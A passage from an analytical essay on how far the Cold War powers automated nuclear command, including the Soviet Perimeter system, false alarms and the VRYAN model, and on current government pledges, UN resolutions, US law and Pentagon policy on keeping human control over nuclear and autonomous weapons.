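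That hold would weaken if allies stopped trusting the supplier. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and other governments could see the risk of depending on American data in a war. An ally that builds its own software to avoid this risk is also free of any limits that came with the American version. If it expects to fight alone for the first days of a war, it has more reason to accept defences that work without people. The countries near Russia that have returned to anti-personnel mines have made a similar choice with a much simpler device.

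## How far the Cold War powers automated nuclear command

A military that expects to lose contact with its commanders has a strong reason to automate. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had this reason for most of the Cold War. Missiles could fly from one country to the other in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive much sooner. Each side feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, and no treaty stopped either from leaving that order to a machine. Both automated much of the work of detecting attacks and sending out orders, but the evidence suggests that both kept people between those steps.

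The evidence is better for the United States, where it includes declassified documents and official inquiries. Outsiders know about the Soviet side mostly from retired officers and weapons designers who gave interviews around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. They contradict one another on how far the automation went.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers first built locks to prevent unauthorized nuclear launches. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked on strategy in the General Staff, recalled that they then turned to guaranteeing a launch if the leadership was dead. Their solution was Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" and credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with making it work before it entered service in 1985.

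Perimeter lay dormant in peacetime. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how the General Staff would have activated it in a crisis. He drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. The General Staff would send a radio bunker south of Moscow part of the codes that normally prevented lower ranks from launching missiles, so the bunker could then act without further instructions.

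Sensors then monitored light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions. If they detected an attack, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, explains that a working link meant someone with authority was probably alive, so the system would wait and eventually shut down. If the link was down, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in the bunker.

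These officers would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about half an hour, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to missiles across the Soviet Union, bypassing the crews at the silos. American intelligence tracked a test in November 1984 in which one rocket took off and a long-range missile followed 40 minutes later. According to Blair, the test looked like an unremarkable exercise.

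Accounts differ on how much the duty officers had to decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, gave the officers a larger role. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), he called them a "human firewall" and said they were to launch only if the leaders had activated the system, the officers had lost all contact with the leaders, and the sensors had detected nuclear explosions.

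It is hard to know how well this firewall would have held. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker, and Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The officers had trained to follow a checklist. They were in the loop, but like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, they would have got almost all their information from the system they were supposed to be checking.

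### The version without people

Hoffman also said that Soviet planners drew up a version of Perimeter without the officers and dropped it because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), contains the fullest testimony on this. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets if the sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. His director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said it "was never realized". Danilevich likewise said that the General Staff had considered an automatic system and judged it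 too dangerous.

Korobushin himself had told the interviewers the opposite nine months earlier. In his account, which Hines and colleagues also published, a system already in place would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader was dead. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said it was switched on only during a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a party official responsible for weapons policy, also said automatic triggers were operational by the early 1980s.

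Surikov's account is somewhat more convincing. A designer has little reason to invent a story in which his superiors rejected his work, whereas Korobushin was arguing that American plans to strike the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Korobushin may also have been describing the system with duty officers without mentioning them. But both interviews survive only as notes, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that such recollections suffer from the passage of time and selective memory. The Soviet Union therefore probably rejected full automation.

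If the Soviet Union did reject a fully automatic system, the main reason was fear of an accident. Danilevich said that such a system could start a nuclear war by mistake, with unpredictable consequences. An American incident shows that this worry was reasonable. In the 1960s the United States placed sensors near cities and bases to report nuclear explosions to command centres. When a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States in November 1965, circuit faults caused two of these sensors to signal explosions that had not happened. A machine that treated reported explosions and lost communications as independent evidence could have mistaken the blackout for an attack, because a single power failure could produce both.

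The Soviet Union also had less need for full automation by the 1980s. Its missiles on trucks and submarines were hard for an enemy to find, and several command posts could each send the launch order. Soviet planners thought a tenth of their arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage in return. Removing the last few officers from the launch process would have made retaliation only slightly more certain.

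Perimeter may have been meant to give Soviet leaders more time. Yarynich and another veteran of the programme told Thompson that its purpose was to restrain their own side. Without it, a leader who received an unclear warning might launch at once for fear of losing the chance. With Perimeter, he could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This favourable account comes from people who built the system, but the logic is sound, because automating a later step in the launch process would have protected leaders' judgment about the warning.

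The Dead Hand also carried a risk, because it would be active only in a crisis, when false signals would be most dangerous. RAND lists a false reading by the system as one of three ways an unintended nuclear war could begin.

Soviet leaders do not seem to have built Perimeter as an irrevocable threat of the kind Schelling described, since they kept it secret throughout the Cold War. Thompson said in an interview with KPBS (2009) that the United States, by contrast, told the Soviet Union about the aircraft from which American officers could order retaliation, because it wanted to deter an attack.

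### The American alternatives

The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders mainly by giving more people authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved advance authority for certain commanders to use them during an attack if they could not reach the president. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents up to Ronald Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Blair called these arrangements an American version of the doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry", because they relied on much the same signs: lost contact with national leaders and nuclear explosions on home soil.

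A commander can notice that something does not make sense, but may also act wrongly or unnecessarily. Rigid orders can also create a risk of automatic escalation, even in a system run entirely by people. Until 1968, American plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or one of the two countries had nothing to do with it. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers considered this dangerous, and he approved new instructions that allowed a more limited response.

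Code locks addressed the opposite danger, that someone would use a weapon without permission. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by very few American soldiers. Two years later President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm them without a code. Many officers worried that the codes would not arrive during a war. The locks also did not give the president sole physical control. According to Blair, the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack themselves.

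Commanders also needed a way to pass on orders after the first explosions. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force kept a command aircraft with a general on board in the air at all times. It also put radio transmitters on a few missiles, which could broadcast launch orders much as Perimeter's command rockets did, but only if a person decided to send them. Korobushin, a Soviet officer, told Hines and colleagues that American airborne command posts were among the signs that the United States was preparing to strike first.

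Both countries also developed plans to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A state that can do this does not need its missiles or leaders to survive the attack. Soviet Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed the idea so strongly that he forbade officials to discuss it, according to testimony that Burr and Savranskaya cite. The Soviet armed forces later emphasised it more anyway. Launch on warning has been part of US nuclear strategy since the late 1970s. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that US officials repeatedly criticised it because of the risk of an accidental launch, but successive presidents kept it.

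Launching on warning leaves the decision to people but gives them very little time. Korobushin described the Soviet timetable for an American missile attack. Satellites would detect the launches about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders would not treat the attack as confirmed until radar picked up the missiles about 14 minutes before impact. The order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles would take another minute to fire. If the leaders took 10 minutes to decide, less than three minutes would remain. Meeting this timetable depended on the leaders being awake, together and willing to believe what they were told, and a sound decision depended on the warning being accurate.

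### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence and at other American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and concluded after about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

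In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at American command centres showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds. The warning centre constantly sent test messages reporting zero incoming missiles, and a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had replaced zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes officers had realised that the numbers were changing without any pattern, that different command centres were seeing different attacks, and that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later while engineers were trying to find it.

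Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later said that an aide woke him at about three in the morning to report 2,200 incoming missiles. He was about to call Carter when the aide rang back to say that other warning systems showed no attack. This probably happened in June 1980, although accounts of the date differ.

The best-known Soviet alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. It had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had a few minutes to report to his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. Petrov later explained that he did not expect the United States to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new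 system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

This account relies heavily on Petrov's own memories, and popular versions often exaggerate his power. He could not have ordered a launch. If Korobushin's description of the procedure is right, Petrov's superiors would still have waited for radar confirmation had he reported a real attack. But they would have been waiting at a time of great tension with the United States, after a trained officer had told them that missiles were coming.

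The case for keeping people in charge is slightly more complicated than these incidents suggest. Officers recognized the two American alarms as false by checking the computer's warning against a second source, which a well-designed machine could also have done. Petrov's idea of how a nuclear war would begin is harder to turn into a rule, although a rule requiring radar confirmation would have had the same effect. People were most valuable because they could doubt the system in ways its designers had not planned for. To do so they needed independent information, which the crew of an activated Perimeter bunker might not have had.

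There is little evidence that the alarms made governments more restrained. The United States moved its testing to separate computers and improved the checks on its warning messages, but it kept the option of launching on warning. An October 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater brought the American alarms to the attention of Congress and the public, while the Soviet government kept Petrov's alarm secret. Perimeter entered service less than two years after that alarm.

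### A computer model of the risk of attack

Soviet intelligence also used a computer to estimate how likely an American attack was. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). The search for signs of these preparations was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when "surprise" was added.

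The computer model, also called VRYAN, used about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic indicators to score the Soviet Union's overall strength against an American score fixed at 100. The most detailed description is in a secret 1990 report by an intelligence advisory board to President George H. W. Bush, which the US government released in 2015. The model's designers believed that a score of 60 would make the Soviet Union safe from a first strike, though they preferred a margin up to 70. They would have considered the country dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The KGB regularly sent the results to the Soviet leadership.

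VRYAN was an early decision-support system that controlled no weapons. It was dangerous because it made a political fear look like a measurement. People had to choose its indicators and weights, and they had no real nuclear attack to test them against. Its inputs were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, officers abroad sent ones they did not believe. Moscow could then treat those reports as confirmation of its fears.

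It is not clear how many Soviet leaders shared this fear. In an interview posted by the National Security Archive, Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but denied that there had been a "war scare" in the General Staff. He thought the KGB might have exaggerated the danger because it did not understand military affairs. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) also suggest that not all Soviet leaders expected an American first strike. The armed forces had their own sources and their own view of the enemy, so leaders were less likely to judge the threat by one model alone.

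Danilevich's account of an earlier model shows a different weakness. Even if a leader has a say in the decision, the people who set the assumptions of the model he depends on have already influenced it. In 1972 the General Staff showed Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders a computer model which predicted that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviets and destroy 85% of the country's industry. During the exercise Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and he asked several times whether it was only an exercise. Danilevich said analysts later changed the model to predict less destruction, which made fighting a nuclear war seem more acceptable.

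### A law requiring a human decision

The United States eventually wrote a requirement for human control into law, but for missile defence rather than nuclear attack. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on destroying Soviet missiles in flight. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, when its engines are burning and it has not yet released its warheads. This lasts only three to five minutes, and officials acknowledged at a Senate hearing in April 1984 that such a defence might have to fire before anyone could reach the president. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, and the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that he himself had not.

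In December 1987 the requirement became section 224 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987). It forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let strategic defences fire on missiles in the boost phase, or in the post-boost phase when they release their warheads, "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The Act's section headings place this rule among other limits on the programme, including a ban on deployment without a further law. Many members of Congress wanted to restrain the whole programme, so concern about computers was probably not the only motive.

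The rule still appeared as current law in the government's February 2025 compilation. Congress left it in place when it repealed a neighbouring section in 2011. The rule matters again because of Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The plans include interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles during the boost phase, which the rule covers. The rule does not cover defences that hit warheads later in flight or the usual use of Patriot against shorter-range missiles.

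Section 224 leaves the Golden Dome programme a good deal of freedom. Congress did not define an appropriate level of authority, so a duty officer might qualify. It also did not clearly require a separate decision for each missile. One officer might approve a response to an attack, and software would then assign and fire hundreds of interceptors. That would probably satisfy the law's wording, but the officer would have perhaps a minute to judge whether the attack was real.

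The law has one practical strength. It applies to planning and funding, so Congress can question officials and examine budgets years before a system enters service. A foreign rival cannot do this, so the law is far better at letting Congress control its own government than at reassuring another one. Congress could also repeal it if members came to believe that requiring a human decision would make the defence too slow.

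### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States consider an automated nuclear response because of the shrinking warning time described earlier. Their system would use AI to detect an attack and carry out responses the president had chosen in advance. They considered alternatives, such as striking first or relying more on forces that could survive an attack, but found them inadequate.

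Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine the following month that the United States should not pursue its own Dead Hand. The main weakness of the proposal is that the United States does not have to launch before an attack lands. Its submarines at sea should survive and could retaliate hours later. A fast attack on Washington might kill the president, but a successor or a commander with advance authority could still give the order. Lowther and McGiffin had identified a real problem with warning time, but better communications and clearer succession would address it without the risk of software mistaking a fault for an attack. Their strongest point is that an enemy might doubt whether those arrangements would work after a surprise attack.

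The Pentagon did not take up the idea. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led its AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that automated launch is a fairly easy danger to rule out. He is more concerned about AI in intelligence and conventional systems, where it could influence a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing. The KGB's model is an early example of this problem.

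### Why people kept the decision

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept people in the nuclear launch process, and their restraint did not depend on verification or mutual trust. Neither could inspect the other's command bunkers, and the Americans watched a test of the Soviet Perimeter system without recognising it. The earlier model predicts this restraint for states that would lose more from an accident than they would gain from automation.

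Limited military value best explains why the Cold War powers did not fully automate nuclear command. Full automation would have added little to retaliatory forces that could already survive an attack, especially once officers in bunkers and aircraft could act in place of leaders who had been killed. Officials also had good reason to fear an accident, since it would have destroyed their own country. States were more willing to automate tasks that people could not do. A human crew could wait an hour to retaliate but could not calculate an incoming warhead's path in seconds, so missile defences such as Safeguard became far more automated than nuclear launch.

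Domestic politics determined how these considerations became policy. In the Soviet Union, if Surikov is right, one general's advice stopped a design that senior civilians had approved. In the United States, Congress wrote the rule on missile defence even though the administration wanted to keep its discretion. Political leaders in both countries also wanted to keep control of their armed forces, and a machine that could start a war threatened that control as much as a disobedient general did.

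Alliances had a smaller effect, although the presence of American weapons on allied bases led Kennedy to order code locks. There is little sign that norms mattered. The Soviet officials who described rejecting the automatic trigger talked about accidents, not about how other countries would judge them, and other countries would not have condemned a system they didn't know about.

This restraint could weaken if nuclear forces became easier to destroy. Shanahan warns that AI might help states find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. A government that could no longer count on these weapons surviving would have more to gain from an immediate automatic response, and would begin to see the officers in the bunker as slowing that response.

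## What nuclear-armed states now promise about human control

The Cold War powers kept people in the launch process without promising each other that they would. In January 2021 an American national commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made public statements along these lines. They broadly agree that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, but differ on whether that control includes the work leading up to a decision to use them.

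### What each government has said

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, has collected the main statements.

| Governments | Occasion | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Joint paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| United States and China | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
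| China | White paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility", and control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
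| Pakistan | Comments to the United Nations | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

The 2022 joint paper is the broadest pledge because it covers the information behind a decision. An officer who judges whether a radar track is a missile helps inform the president, so under this wording a machine could not take over that judgement entirely. But the three governments did not define which actions are "critical". Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, points out that the paper does not mention AI. The governments presented the commitment as a continuation of long-standing policy.

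Britain had made a narrower promise two months earlier in its defence AI strategy, which said that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue however it used AI in its strategic systems. This wording allows extensive use of AI as long as a politician still gives the order.

The American wording has shifted slightly. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" but left out the reference to all critical actions. The new wording could allow software to handle some critical steps without a person, although there is no sign that officials intended this change.

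The Biden–Xi statement is the only pledge in the table that two rivals made together, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could rely wholly on an AI system's warning, pick a response from a list the system drew up, and still keep that promise. China's later white paper applies to weapons more generally and gives preventing "unauthorized actions" as the reason for human control.

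Russia promises a decisive role for human judgement and calls this approach "an immutable constant". It has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but it leaves Russia free to decide what counts as control. India's pledge is a single sentence in a speech by its foreign secretary. Pakistan said it supports a principle to which "some states" have committed themselves, and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France all endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea that repeats the broad wording of the joint paper.

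The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily make promises about how it would control them. North Korea has come close to promising the opposite of human control, in a law adopted in September 2022 that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. But "automatic" may only mean that officers would follow standing orders, as American commanders with advance authority would have done in the Cold War.

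Governments have also removed this commitment from agreements. In 2023 the US State Department drafted a declaration on responsible military use of AI for other countries to join, and the draft included the joint paper's broad wording. According to Shanahan, the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### What the promises leave to machines

None of these pledges rules out AI in early warning, targeting or advice. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep the AI subordinate to human authority. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told a House committee that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped to interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes Correll in a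 speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

In September 2025, between these two statements, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear-armed state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He and Correll could both be right if the command uses AI mainly to sort intelligence and support conventional operations. But the indirect influence that worries Shanahan makes the rule on human control harder to apply.

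American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to act. The narrower pledges clearly cover only deciding. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems that support these functions, and many conventional sensors and networks feed information into those systems or could feed it.

Suppose an image-recognition model misidentifies a group of trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst includes the finding in an intelligence summary. A language model condenses that summary for a planning staff, who use it to draft options for the president. Someone approves the work at every stage, but each person accepts the previous stage's output as fact. Automation bias makes such an error harder to catch, particularly in a crisis, and an enemy could try to plant one.

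Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. He judged in 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for this work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a leader would still need to know which parts of an assessment a model produced.

Targeting raises a similar problem. Kimball describes proposals for software that would give a president a menu of nuclear and conventional responses soon after an attack. The president would still choose, which would satisfy every pledge in the table, but the software would have determined the options. Kimball fears that such a menu would leave out more creative ways of ending a crisis. He also warns against the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, because an attack on the conventional side of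 a shared network might look like an attack on the nuclear side.

### Whether AI could make warning more reliable

The main argument for allowing AI into these systems is that it could make a mistaken war less likely. Shanahan accepts that it might improve early warning and track an adversary's forces more consistently, but he thinks the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. Software could continuously check one source against another, as officers did during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If it did this faster than people can, leaders would have more of the half hour between launch and impact to think.

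Better warning software could spare leaders many false alarms, but most of the remaining alarms could still be false because real attacks are so rare. Suppose one in every 100,000 suspicious signals comes from a real attack, and a warning system detects every real attack but also wrongly confirms one in every 1,000 harmless signals. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. If AI reduces the error rate to one in 10,000, it will raise about ten, so an alarm will still be false about ten times out of eleven. These figures are invented, but any system for detecting something so rare has the same difficulty. Officers who have come to trust the improved system may also be less willing to doubt its alarms.

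Nobody can measure an AI system's real error rate with much confidence without data from a real nuclear war. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, warns that a system might perform well in simulations but struggle in real use. An adversary could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignored certain threats, and the corruption might go unnoticed until a crisis.

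AI is probably safest in early warning when it can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot raise one. If a state's submarines could retaliate hours later, wrongly dismissing a real attack would be terrible, but the state could still respond, whereas wrongly confirming a false alarm could start a war. A state with only a few vulnerable missiles might judge the two errors differently.

### The votes at the United Nations

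In December 2025 the other members of the United Nations asked the nuclear-armed states to accept a version of what those states had already promised. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution, demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems would "not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. It also asked them to report voluntarily on how they carried out those policies, as far as national security allowed.

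No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. A committee of the Assembly had approved the text in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

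The resolution asked for more than most of these governments had promised, so their objections do not necessarily mean that the promises were insincere. It called for disclosure and for human control over whole command systems, not just the decision to launch. RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits to these systems. The Assembly had acknowledged that AI might help with disarmament, for instance in verifying it, but did not mention better early warning. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan complained that the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

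Russia objected that it was premature to debate the matter in the General Assembly before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. This argument is weaker because those states are not holding such talks.

The United States also seems to have objected to the forum. On the same day, it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats feared the broader text would lead towards "a global governance regime". Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution, so their votes against the nuclear one are better evidence of an objection to its content than the American vote is.

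The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in autumn 2026. It is not yet clear whether the nuclear-armed states have changed their positions there. Other governments have kept pressing the issue. In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, described a Mexican initiative to ensure that people always make the decision to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). The initiative would extend the principle of human control to chemical and biological weapons.

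At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). They reject the treaty, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on AI.

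### Talks among the nuclear powers

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have turned their separate statements into a common one at the treaty's 2026 review conference. The United States and Russia included their pledges in their national reports, and France referred to the 2022 joint paper. But the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Kimball writes that the five insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations, and that the American delegation concentrated on China's growing arsenal. He does not mention a dispute over human control, so the failure is only weak evidence that the five disagree about it.

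Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, while that conference was still under way. Shortly beforehand, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm the 2024 statement and then discuss what each side would do if an AI error caused an emergency. The American team had already raised the idea of an AI hotline. The Arms Control Association's list of pledges, reviewed in July, included no new joint statement by the two leaders. The association also found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to define or enforce the principle of human control.

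By September relations had not improved enough to produce such talks. Kimball wrote in an editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons since February, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired. He urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on AI and nuclear risk at a further summit due in Washington that month.

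Wider meetings have produced little more. At a United Nations exchange in Geneva in June 2026, many participants stressed that people must make decisions about nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. But most of the discussion was about conventional war, and Kimball called these exchanges inconclusive.

In a July appeal from Rome, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts asked governments to act at once, with help from AI companies and researchers, to prevent the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Speaking to the laureates that month, Kimball proposed more specific rules. Governments would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems and would not let AI choose nuclear targets. They would also report regularly to a group of experts on the tools they use. These rules would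 close several gaps in the pledges, but they would require states to give up tools their armed forces want and to reveal more about some of their most secret systems.

### American law

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy is weaker than the prohibition in the 1987 law on missile defence. It is also narrower than the promise the administration makes to other governments, because the principle covers carrying out an order but not the information that led to it.

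In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stronger language in its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted the new version as part of a wider set of rules on military AI, drawn largely from a Democratic bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee did not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier. In July the text was still a committee draft that needed approval from both houses of Congress and the president's signature to become law.

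A later president could abandon a commitment made in a national report more easily than a statutory ban. But Congress would still have to define what counts as a decision. If software reports that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and the president agrees within two minutes, the president has legally made the decision.

### A promise that may cost nothing

Giving up automated launch barely counts as restraint under the test described at the start, because most nuclear-armed states would gain little from automating launches. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all have submarines that could retaliate after an attack. North Korea has more reason to fear losing its leader and its weapons at the start of a war, and it has not promised to keep launch decisions under human control.

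The limits of the pledges also suggest that governments gave up little by making them. Governments have been most willing to make promises about launch, where automation would add least. They have kept their freedom in early warning and targeting, where they expect AI to help, and the Senate committee made the same distinction. The joint paper of 2022 is the exception, because a strict reading of "informing" would prevent its three signatories from leaving the assessment of an attack to software. It is hard to tell whether they read it that way. None of the governments has named, in its statements, a system that it cancelled or changed to comply.

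A promise can be useful even if a state gives up nothing by making it. Chatham House credits the Biden–Xi statement with reducing concerns that major powers might consider automating launch decisions, and with showing that they could agree on the subject. Such reassurance could lead both states to choose human control in the assurance game described earlier. But a state planning to automate would also want its rival to hold back, so it would make the same promise, and the rival could not tell from the words alone whether the promise was sincere.

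The American pledge has at least survived a change of government. The Trump administration repeated it while turning against other international efforts on military AI, which suggests both that the principle has support in both parties and that the pledge did not restrict anything the new administration wanted to do. It would face a harder test if officials began to want an automatic response, for instance because submarines had become easier to find. Their opponents could then cite a promise that presidents of both parties had made.

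## How governments and armies now treat autonomous weapons and AI targeting

Most governments lose little by promising to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. They would lose more by making the same promise about conventional war, where the need for speed and the jamming of communications create daily pressure to automate, and they have promised less. Most of their rules describe how to develop autonomous weapons carefully rather than which ones to give up.

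### The American directive

The United States has had a published policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The January 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

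The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained at international talks that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it in advance by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what kinds of target it may attack. The directive therefore does not require a person in the loop, or even on the loop.

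It does put conditions on design. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off and get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such a rule might have helped the Patriot battalion that destroyed an American F-18 in 2003, whose officer did not expect that an order to ready the launchers would cause a launch.

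Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Several kinds of weapon are exempt.

| Kind of weapon | Extra senior review |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Defends bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, under an operator's supervision, by firing at equipment and not people | No |
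| Defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

The exemptions apply where there is pressure to automate. Patriot's supervised automatic mode, for example, fits the second row. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The Army switched on Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 for much the same reason, so the waiver is likely to matter most when the pressure to automate is greatest.

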